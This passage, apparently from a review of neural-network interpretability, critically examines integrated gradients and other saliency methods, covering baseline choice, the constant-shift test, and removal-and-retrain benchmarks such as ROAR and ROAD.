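Sundararajan and colleagues had already given the basis for a defence. They argued that assigning blame to a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output under both p and q, so a score of 1 is correct for both. The mistake is to use that score to predict the effect of a small change to the input. Ancona and colleagues drew the same distinction, between global and local scores, with their investment example.

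The defence succeeds for p and q, where each feature acts separately, but it is weaker when features interact. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either input back to zero lowers the output by 1, while integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½. The scores add up to the effect of resetting both inputs, but neither equals the effect of resetting its input alone.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions, within a stated error, and if training prepared the model for those interventions. Completeness guarantees a correct prediction for only one intervention, replacing the entire input with the baseline. It does not guarantee that the training data included anything like the baseline or the faded images along the path. Wang and colleagues call the axioms desirable but warn that they may not be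 enough to produce a useful explanation.

People also use the scores for questions the defence excludes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their theorem does not directly cover this case, because it needs a feature with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. But the inference is still unsafe, since a Shapley value is an average and can be near zero when a criterion helps in some combinations of criteria and harms in others.

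Integrated gradients can still help find a fault that someone then confirms by other means. In another chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

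### Unstable scores and correlated features

None of the axioms requires similar inputs to get similar scores. For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1). The output is the same at both points, but all the credit moves from one feature to the other. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that ReLU and max functions can make the scores change arbitrarily fast in this way. They also proved that the scores change at a limited rate if the gradient does. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* starts from a different list of axioms, which includes stability, and similarly finds that integrated gradients is stable against small changes to the input if the network's gradient varies smoothly, which it does not in ReLU networks.

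Feature rankings can also be unstable between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that one closely follows another. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and does not refer to the sum of the scores. If income and tax rise together, one good model may rely mainly on income and an equally good one mainly on tax. A ranking faithful to each model must reverse the order of the two features, so it cannot be stable across models. Integrated gradients computes its scores from one model at a time, so it does not prevent such reversals.

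*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that integrated gradients and many other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the task is to recover the signal. The model x₁ − x₂ does this perfectly. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of −x₂, although x₂ alone gives no information about the signal. That score is correct for the model, which uses x₂ to cancel the noise. But it would mislead a researcher who took it as evidence that x₂ and the target are related, and no axiom in the table concerns the target.

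Networks with known workings allow a more direct check of the scores. *WOMBAT* (2026) builds such networks for molecules and traces individual failures of integrated gradients step by step. In one case, an atom outside the group that the network should detect gained influence once the path was far enough from the baseline. A small change to that atom altered an activation in a neighbouring atom, and the effect passed along the molecule to the output. This contributed to an unfaithful map even though the method satisfies every axiom in the table.

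## Which baseline should integrated gradients use?

Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (0, 1), where it equals 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the scores (0, 1). With a baseline of (1, 1), it gives (−3, 0). Both results are correct. The first explains why the output is 1 rather than 0, its value at (0, 0), and the second explains why it is 1 rather than 4, its value at (1, 1).

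Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. With a black baseline, the black pixel x₁ gets a score of zero even though it has three times the weight of x₂. Its weight makes no difference because every score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for x₁. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this effect in an ImageNet classifier, whose map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. The paper also describes a hypothetical model of health risks and a patient with a blood sugar level of zero. With a zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

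"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," which introduced integrated gradients, accepts that a feature equal to its baseline value gets no attribution, because it treats that feature as absent. But a baseline value can also be a real value. A black pixel can be part of a black object, and a blood sugar level of zero would be dangerously low, not missing.

### One prediction, four explanations

In climate science, choosing a baseline can amount to choosing a research question. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on simulated temperature maps. It estimates the global mean temperature without natural fluctuations such as El Niño from a single year's map. The network predicted 15.4°C for a map of 2022, and they explained this one prediction with four baselines.

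| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the scores | Where the largest scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4 | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

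The first map mostly shows that the tropics and subtropics are warm. The second shows which regions led the network to identify 2022 as warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a great deal in the second map but little in the first.

Mamalakis and colleagues also ran Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, and got almost identical maps whenever the two methods had the same baseline. Methods that seem to disagree may therefore differ only in their baselines. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found a similar pattern in a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, like the weather. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, both with the average state as baseline, gave similar scores. Gradient times input and most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which have a built-in reference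 of zero, formed a second group with similar scores.

### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether a map stays the same when the data change in a way that doesn't affect the network's output. If f₁(x) = 3x and 1 is added to every input, the network f₂(x) = 3x − 3 compensates, so f₁ at x = 1 and f₂ at x = 2 both give 3. Both gradients are also 3, but gradient times input is 3 for f₁ and 6 for f₂.

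They did the same with an MNIST classifier. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and corrected the first layer's bias terms:

b₂ = b₁ − w · m, where m is the shift

All later activations are then the same for both networks. The gradient and guided backpropagation also produced identical maps for both. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation failed the test. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset.

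Next they shifted each pixel by a different amount, in a chequered pattern. Integrated gradients now failed with the black baseline as well, and the chequers appeared in its map. They even worked out a shift that would make gradient times input display a hand-drawn cat. If ŝ is the drawing, the shift is

m = ŝ / ∇S − x

with the division done pixel by pixel. They limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat showed up in the maps from integrated gradients too, with either baseline.

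Tan (2022) replied in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that the comparison is unfair because the data shift but the zero baseline does not. In the shifted MNIST images, zero is the value of a white pixel, so the first map compares the digit with a black image and the second compares it with a white one. Shifting the baseline with the data removes the difference. In the small example, f₂ with a baseline of 1 gives 3 × (2 − 1) = 3, the same as f₁.

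This holds in general, and Lundstrom and colleagues call the property affine scale invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves it by changing one input at a time, so the proof also covers shifts that differ from pixel to pixel, including the chequers and the cat. Tan nevertheless reports that moving the baseline did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift. An exact shift cancels out of the formula and cannot produce this result, so something else in that experiment must have differed.

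The test is a good argument against specifying a baseline as a number, though it does not refute integrated gradients. Many image classifiers receive pixels with the average colour subtracted, so zero means that colour rather than black. With gradient times input, the user cannot choose the baseline, so preprocessing determines what the map compares the image with.

### From black images to training examples

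Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a black image. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Baseline | Formula | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Black | x′ᵢ = 0 | Black pixels always score zero |
| Farthest image | x′ᵢ = 1 if xᵢ < ½, otherwise 0 | Contains the outlines of the original |
| Blurred | x′ = G_σ ∗ x, a weighted average of neighbouring pixels | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
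| Uniform noise | x′ᵢ drawn from U(0, 1) | Some pixels match the input by chance |
| Gaussian noise | x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε, with ε from N(0, σ²), kept between 0 and 1 | Chance matches; with small σ, still shows the original |
| Training images | x′ drawn from the training set | Needs many samples |

The farthest image guarantees that every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But it resembles a harsh negative of the photograph, and doesn't really represent the absence of information.

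Averaging the maps for many random baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. Computing a full integral for each one would be slow, so Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw a new baseline and a single random point on its path each time:

expected gradientsᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ], with x′ from the training data and α from U(0, 1)

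They wanted to penalise undesirable maps during training, and one sample per training step was enough for this. The scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the training data. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the only training examples for f = 3x₁ + x₂, the black pixel at (0, 1) now gets a score of −1.5, and the other pixel gets 0.5. These add up to −1, the output of 1 minus the average output of 2.

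However, averaging over baselines does not fully remove the blindness. In a linear model, the average equals the result for a single baseline at their mean. With uniform noise, mid-grey pixels therefore get no credit, and with training images, pixels of average colour get none. Gaussian noise centred on the input does worst. Its mean is the input, so every score averages to zero, apart from the effect of limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1. In a deep network, the gradient varies between baselines, so the scores cancel only partly.

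Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients outperformed integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks. The margins were mostly small, such as 3.731 against 3.667 and 0.906 against 0.905. Their p-value of 0.00007 assumes the benchmarks are independent, but all 18 are variants of one procedure applied to synthetic data with correlated features.

### Why removal scores did not settle it

Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the highest-scored pixels and recorded how far the logit fell. They replaced the pixels with either the mean or blurred copies. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the removed pixels were replaced with blurred copies. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines scored about the same, only slightly better than random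 maps. The object is usually in the middle of the photograph, so almost any map has its centre there.

They did not declare a winner. The blurred baseline's success suggests that a removal test favours baselines that resemble the way it replaces pixels, and they wondered whether uniform noise would win if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise. They also gave every method 500 samples, although averaging over many baselines takes more samples than using a single one. They chose the amounts of blur and noise somewhat arbitrarily. As Sundararajan and colleagues had objected, the network was not trained on images damaged in this way.

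*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first problem arises even in linear models. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the output changes by wᵢxᵢ, so the test favours integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If it means adding random noise, the expected change depends only on the weight, and the test favours the plain gradient. A removal score therefore cannot show which baseline is right, because the test itself requires choosing one.

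### Letting the network decide what is neutral

Black looks empty to a person, but a network may not treat it that way. When Picard and colleagues filled whole images with common replacements, the classifier still confidently predicted a class for most of them. Tan therefore defines the baseline by the network's own uncertainty, as the input with the highest entropy H in its predicted probabilities:

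x′ = argmax H(softmax(S(x)))

Gradient ascent finds one such input, which is used as the baseline for every image. On small artificial datasets where Tan knew which features determined the label, the baselines with the highest entropy also gave the most accurate scores. The MNIST results are weaker evidence, because there Tan used a vote among several attribution methods as the ground truth.

A network can be equally uncertain about many inputs. Suppose the difference between two logits is 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, and the input is (1, 1), where the difference is 2. Each baseline in the table makes the two classes equally likely.

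| Neutral baseline | Scores |
|---|---|
| (⅔, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (⅓, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (3, −1) |

Requiring a neutral baseline fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how that sum is divided among the input features. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) accept that neutral inputs form a boundary between the classes. They sample points on this boundary and use a fixed criterion to choose one as the baseline for each input. So far they have tested this method only on synthetic data.

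*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) constructs a baseline from each photograph instead of choosing one in advance. It changes the photograph in small steps that bring the predicted class probabilities closer to equal, and integrates the gradient along the way. The final image is the baseline, though its class probabilities may not be exactly equal. To evaluate the maps, Martino and Tschiatschek added pixels in order of score and checked whether the network's confidence rose in step with the scores. On this test, where higher is better, *FRInGe* reached 0.597 on ResNet-18, against 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients, and 0.761 against 0.673 on Inception-v3.

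Part of this gain comes from the method's penalties on rough changes to the image, rather than from neutrality. Its scores were lower without those penalties.

### Other paths

Some researchers have tried to make the baseline less important by changing the path. Guided integrated gradients moves first along the features with small partial derivatives. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace the straight line with a series of less and less blurred copies of the image. This method uses a fixed baseline, since the path still has to start from a heavily blurred image, although they say it eliminates the baseline for perception tasks. Martino and Tschiatschek found that the blurred path had the best conventional removal scores of the ten existing methods they tested, but they point out that their test also removed pixels by blurring them.

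*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how much the baseline matters for different paths. It reports a removal-based score, where higher is better, for a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet images.

| Path | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral (coarse structure first) | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

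Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred one nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients. Each path did best with a different baseline, so comparing paths using only the zero baseline would exaggerate the new method's advantage.

Another group of methods samples baselines in a way inspired by Shapley values. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) credits these methods with eliminating the dependence on a baseline, but someone still has to choose what to sample from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is right that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and it includes a checklist for reporting them.

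### Text

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a zero vector as the baseline for each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. A photograph can contain black, but the zero vector is usually not the embedding of any word. Another possible baseline is the padding token, which brings short texts up to a standard length. It has an embedding but is not a word. Points between a word's embedding and either baseline generally match no word, so most of the path is unlike anything the model has processed.

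The constant-shift argument also applies here. If a network begins by taking weighted sums of the embeddings, a developer could add the same vector to every embedding, correct the bias terms and leave all predictions unchanged. The zero vector would then be in a different place relative to the word embeddings. Kindermans and colleagues warn that such failures are harder to notice in text and audio, because the map would not contain a recognizable picture, such as a cat, that reveals the problem.

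Another sentence can serve as the baseline. To explain why a model rates "the film was great" as positive, one could compare it with "the film was dull". The three words that stay the same get a score of zero, and "great" gets the entire difference. This shows exactly how much replacing "dull" with "great" changes the output, but not whether the model also relied on "film". Researchers who look for circuits inside language models use corrupted prompts similarly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also lists a paraphrase as an option, which would show how the wording affects the output when the meaning stays the same.

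### When the question supplies the baseline

A baseline can be justified independently of the map it produces if someone can say what the input should be compared with before seeing the map. The average climate of 1850–1880 is a good baseline for asking what makes 2022 warmer, whatever the map looks like. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's predicted risk has risen could use last year's scan as the baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek cite a particle physics study that averages over background events, the ordinary collisions from which physicists want to distinguish a rare signal.

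The network's output at the baseline should also suit the question. Last year's scan is a suitable baseline for explaining a rise in predicted risk only if the network gave it a lower risk than the current scan. Even then, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the straight line between two realistic states can pass through physically impossible ones.

The question "Why did the network choose 'gazelle'?" does not specify an image to compare against. Mamalakis and colleagues think one uninformative baseline is enough for classification because the other classes already provide the contrast, but the three neutral baselines above show that a contrast between classes does not determine a baseline image. It is safer to compute maps for several baselines and report each map with its baseline. A region that scores highly in all of them is a better candidate for further testing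 than one that scores highly in only one.

Choosing the baseline that gives the most sensible picture can hide a feature the network relies on. Sturmfels and colleagues altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. Removing the corner confirmed that their network had come to rely on it. Expected gradients with training images highlighted the corner, while a blurred edge detector outlined the digit and looked more convincing. For an image of a 0, integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the corner a score of zero, because the corner is also black.

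## Do the highlighted pixels matter to the model?

A removal test checks a saliency map against the network's behaviour. It ranks the pixels by score, replaces the highest-scored ones with the average colour or a blurred copy, and records how far the predicted probability falls. It then replaces the next group, and so on. If the map has found the pixels that the network relies on, the probability should fall quickly. A common measure, as defined by Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, averages the fall over L steps:

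AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), with k running from 1 to L

Here xₖ is the image after k steps and f is the probability the network assigns to the class it originally predicted. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.45. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.3.

One common variant removes the lowest-scored pixels first, so the probability should hardly fall. Another, insertion, starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scored regions back. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* uses both insertion and deletion, and rescales each curve by its highest and lowest values because networks can differ in overall confidence.

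The main flaw of removal tests, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised, is that the network never saw photographs full of grey holes in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

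### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), on this observation. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, and trained new networks from scratch on the modified images. If a map is good, removing the pixels it scores highest should greatly reduce accuracy even after retraining. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives test accuracy after 90% removal.

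| Ranking used for removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
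| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

All three basic methods did worse than random removal, except that guided backpropagation slightly beat it on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. The exception appears in Hooker and colleagues' own results, though they say the methods did worse at every level of removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the gradient alone, leaving 83.1% accuracy on Food 101.

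SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. The variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the two maps are nearly identical wherever positive and negative gradients cancel. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these maps did so well, but noticed that removing their top-ranked pixels erased whole objects, while the pixels removed using the other methods were scattered over the image.

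The basic methods did poorly partly because of how the test treated signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so removing the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative scores, which may matter just as much. Their other results fit this explanation. On ImageNet, networks trained on only the most positive tenth of pixels by gradient reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for the most negative tenth and about 63.5% for a random tenth. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the score, all three basic methods slightly outperformed random removal. That is still a weak result, but Simonyan and colleagues had used absolute values from the start, so it isn't fair to call their map worse than random.

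Integrated gradients also scored poorly in later experiments on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop for either integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM did much better than integrated gradients, and concluded that satisfying axioms is no substitute for benchmarking.

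### Whose evidence did the test remove?

Retraining produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that relies on a feature x₁ when another feature, x₂, would have served equally well. A correct map highlights x₁. When x₁ is removed, a new model learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate, so the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop once all the redundant features are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal. But a map faithful to the first model need not rank x₂ highly, so x₂ may be among the last features removed.

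A small experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining also shows this difficulty. They generated data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. All 16 also contained the same noise, in different amounts. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which they counted as an error of the older test. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

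However, the best linear model for these data uses the 12 other features to estimate and subtract the noise, as the model x₁ − x₂ in the earlier example used its suppressor variable. Removing these features does damage that model. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the removed pixels carried, which can differ from how much the original network relied on them.

### Rankings that reverse

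Tomsett and colleagues kept the original network and checked whether different removal scores agree. They compared five methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86% accuracy: the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and an edge detector. When they removed the highest-scored pixels first, gradient times input performed best if they replaced those pixels with the average colour, and SHAP performed best if they used random colours.

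When the lowest-scored pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to flat areas such as sky, and painting these a uniform colour removes little that helps identify the object. An edge detector can therefore do well on this test without using the network.

Gradient times input and SHAP had a different problem because their lowest scores are negative and mark pixels that count against the predicted class. Removing those pixels should raise the class's probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident about 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than random removal.

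The ranking of saliency methods also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Values below 0.65 are usually considered unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether it gives the best map for a particular image. They studied only one network and present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

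### Filling the holes less visibly

Retraining can also make scores misleading, because a network can learn from the shape of the holes left by removed pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the hole to classify the image, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

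Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, described the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the altered image x′ and the mask M that records which pixels are gone,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only I(C; x′ | M), the information in the remaining pixel values. The next term, I(C; M), is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can cancel I(C; M), but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, as it is when every removed pixel has the same colour. A network trained on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

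Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the holes harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing high-scored pixels first and once by removing low-scored pixels first. With a constant fill colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

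The order of the methods changed as well. Among four versions of integrated gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad rose from last to first when the highest-scored pixels were removed first. The squared version and VarGrad, which had done well for Hooker and colleagues, came last. The new filling does not fully explain this reversal, because both had already trailed plain integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 when removed pixels were filled with the constant colour. Rong and colleagues showed that their test is more consistent, but its rankings could still be wrong.

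### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAD does not remove. They erased half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, either as randomly scattered pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels erased and 28% with a rectangle erased, although neither mask depends on the network. The gap arises because neighbouring pixels are so similar that scattered ones are easy to guess from what remains, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

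They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods, along with an edge detector's output and random scores, before using them to choose which pixels to remove. On three datasets, a slight Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Without added blur, the smoothness of a method's masks predicted most of the differences in ROAR accuracy, with R² between 0.82 and 0.95. Grad-CAM did not benefit from blurring, probably because its maps are already coarse.

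Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, as Song and colleagues point out, because the blur uses only the map. But this does not prove that the better scores are undeserved, since blurring can also average out noise and make information already in the map easier to use. The comparison between scattered pixels and rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because those masks contain no information about the network that a blur could bring out. This bias is also a likely reason for the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects.

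### Images with a known answer

Some researchers avoid the problem by building datasets in which they know what a network must use. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A saliency map for the object network should give the dog a much higher score than a map for the scene network does. Removing the dog leaves an ordinary photograph of the scene, so the test doesn't rely on images with greyed-out regions.

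They added two measures. For the scene network, a pasted object should score lower than the scenery it covers. If they adjust a pasted dog until it leaves all the logits nearly unchanged, that region's score should hardly change either. The ranking of the methods depended on the measure. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) report in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that these tests showed several methods are more likely than the plain gradient to highlight something unimportant.

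Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. When it appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in every scene, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could classify scenes from the background alone, even when the dog is informative. The fall to 78% shows that this network did use the dog, though perhaps not in every image.

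To rule out such alternatives, Zhou and colleagues gave photographs of two similar bird species random labels, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. They then altered the images with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the hue of a region. A network can beat chance on new images only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. For these, they calculated the share of a map's total score that fell inside the region F where the alteration could appear:

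share = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods, which included the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image.

This is a strict measure. Suppose the region covers 5% of the image and each pixel inside it scores ten times as high as each pixel outside. The region's share is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%, although anyone looking at the heatmap would notice the region at once. The results show that the methods spread their scores too widely, but not that a person would miss the watermark.

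### Gradients where the evidence could have been

Shah and colleagues concentrated on the plain gradient and ranked pixels by its size, so the problem with signs does not arise. They trained one set of new networks on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked, and subtracted the accuracies:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Small fully connected networks gave a positive difference on photographs of house numbers but did no better than random on Fashion MNIST. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive on all four datasets and grew with the strength of the attacks used in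 training.

Retraining cannot show what the original network relied on, so they also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels determine the label. One half of each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other half contains a fixed pattern of lines. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed their predictions, yet their gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

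Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks every place where a digit could appear, and called this feature leakage. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' maps highlighted only the top half, as they had predicted. They also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the simplest case, the input has ten entries. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and its sign gives the label. The other nine are zero. One classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin has an equally large gradient at all five positions.

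The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ shows why. If x₃ is 1 and the other inputs are 0, the gradient is 1 for all five inputs. These gradients are correct because raising x₁ would raise the output as much as raising x₃. But only x₃ contributed to this prediction, and gradient times input attributes the whole prediction to it. In the terms of Ancona and colleagues, leakage in this example comes from treating a local score as a global one. Multiplying by the input would not solve the problem in BlockMNIST, because the uninformative half of each image is not blank.

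Adversarial training can prevent leakage because it makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. In the ten-entry example, Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every input. A function that stays flat until an input exceeds 0.35 would have no gradient at the four empty positions and a clear one at x₃. Shah and colleagues left open how this works in larger networks. Adversarial training is also of little help to someone who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

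### Where gradient methods rank now

Removal tests can disagree even on a simple function. Zhou and colleagues mention a model that responds if either of two features is present, such as f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1). At (1, 1), removing x₁ changes nothing, so its score in a deletion test is 0. Adding x₁ to a blank input raises the output from 0 to 1, so its score in an insertion test is 1. The gradient is (0, 0), and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (½, ½). All of these results are correct, but each comes from a different change to the input.

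When a photograph contains only one object, a method can also do well on occlusion tests just by finding that object. This probably helped guided backpropagation beat the gradient in the tests by Binder and colleagues. Guided backpropagation fails a randomization test because its map does not depend on the last layer.

Recent work has not produced a stable ranking of attribution methods. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates methods across several settings because results from a single setting can mislead. The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. It also cites a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction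 was below 0.5. A method's own settings can also change its rank, as the choice of baseline did in the earlier comparison of integration paths.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports that its maps outperform methods applied to an already trained network. But those maps come from a specially designed vision transformer, so the result depends on both the network and the map, and does not show how gradient methods rank on an ordinary transformer.

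Results from images may not carry over to language models either. Song and colleagues caution that their evidence comes mainly from images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and that the biases may differ in text. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, which raises the same doubt as greying out part of a photograph.

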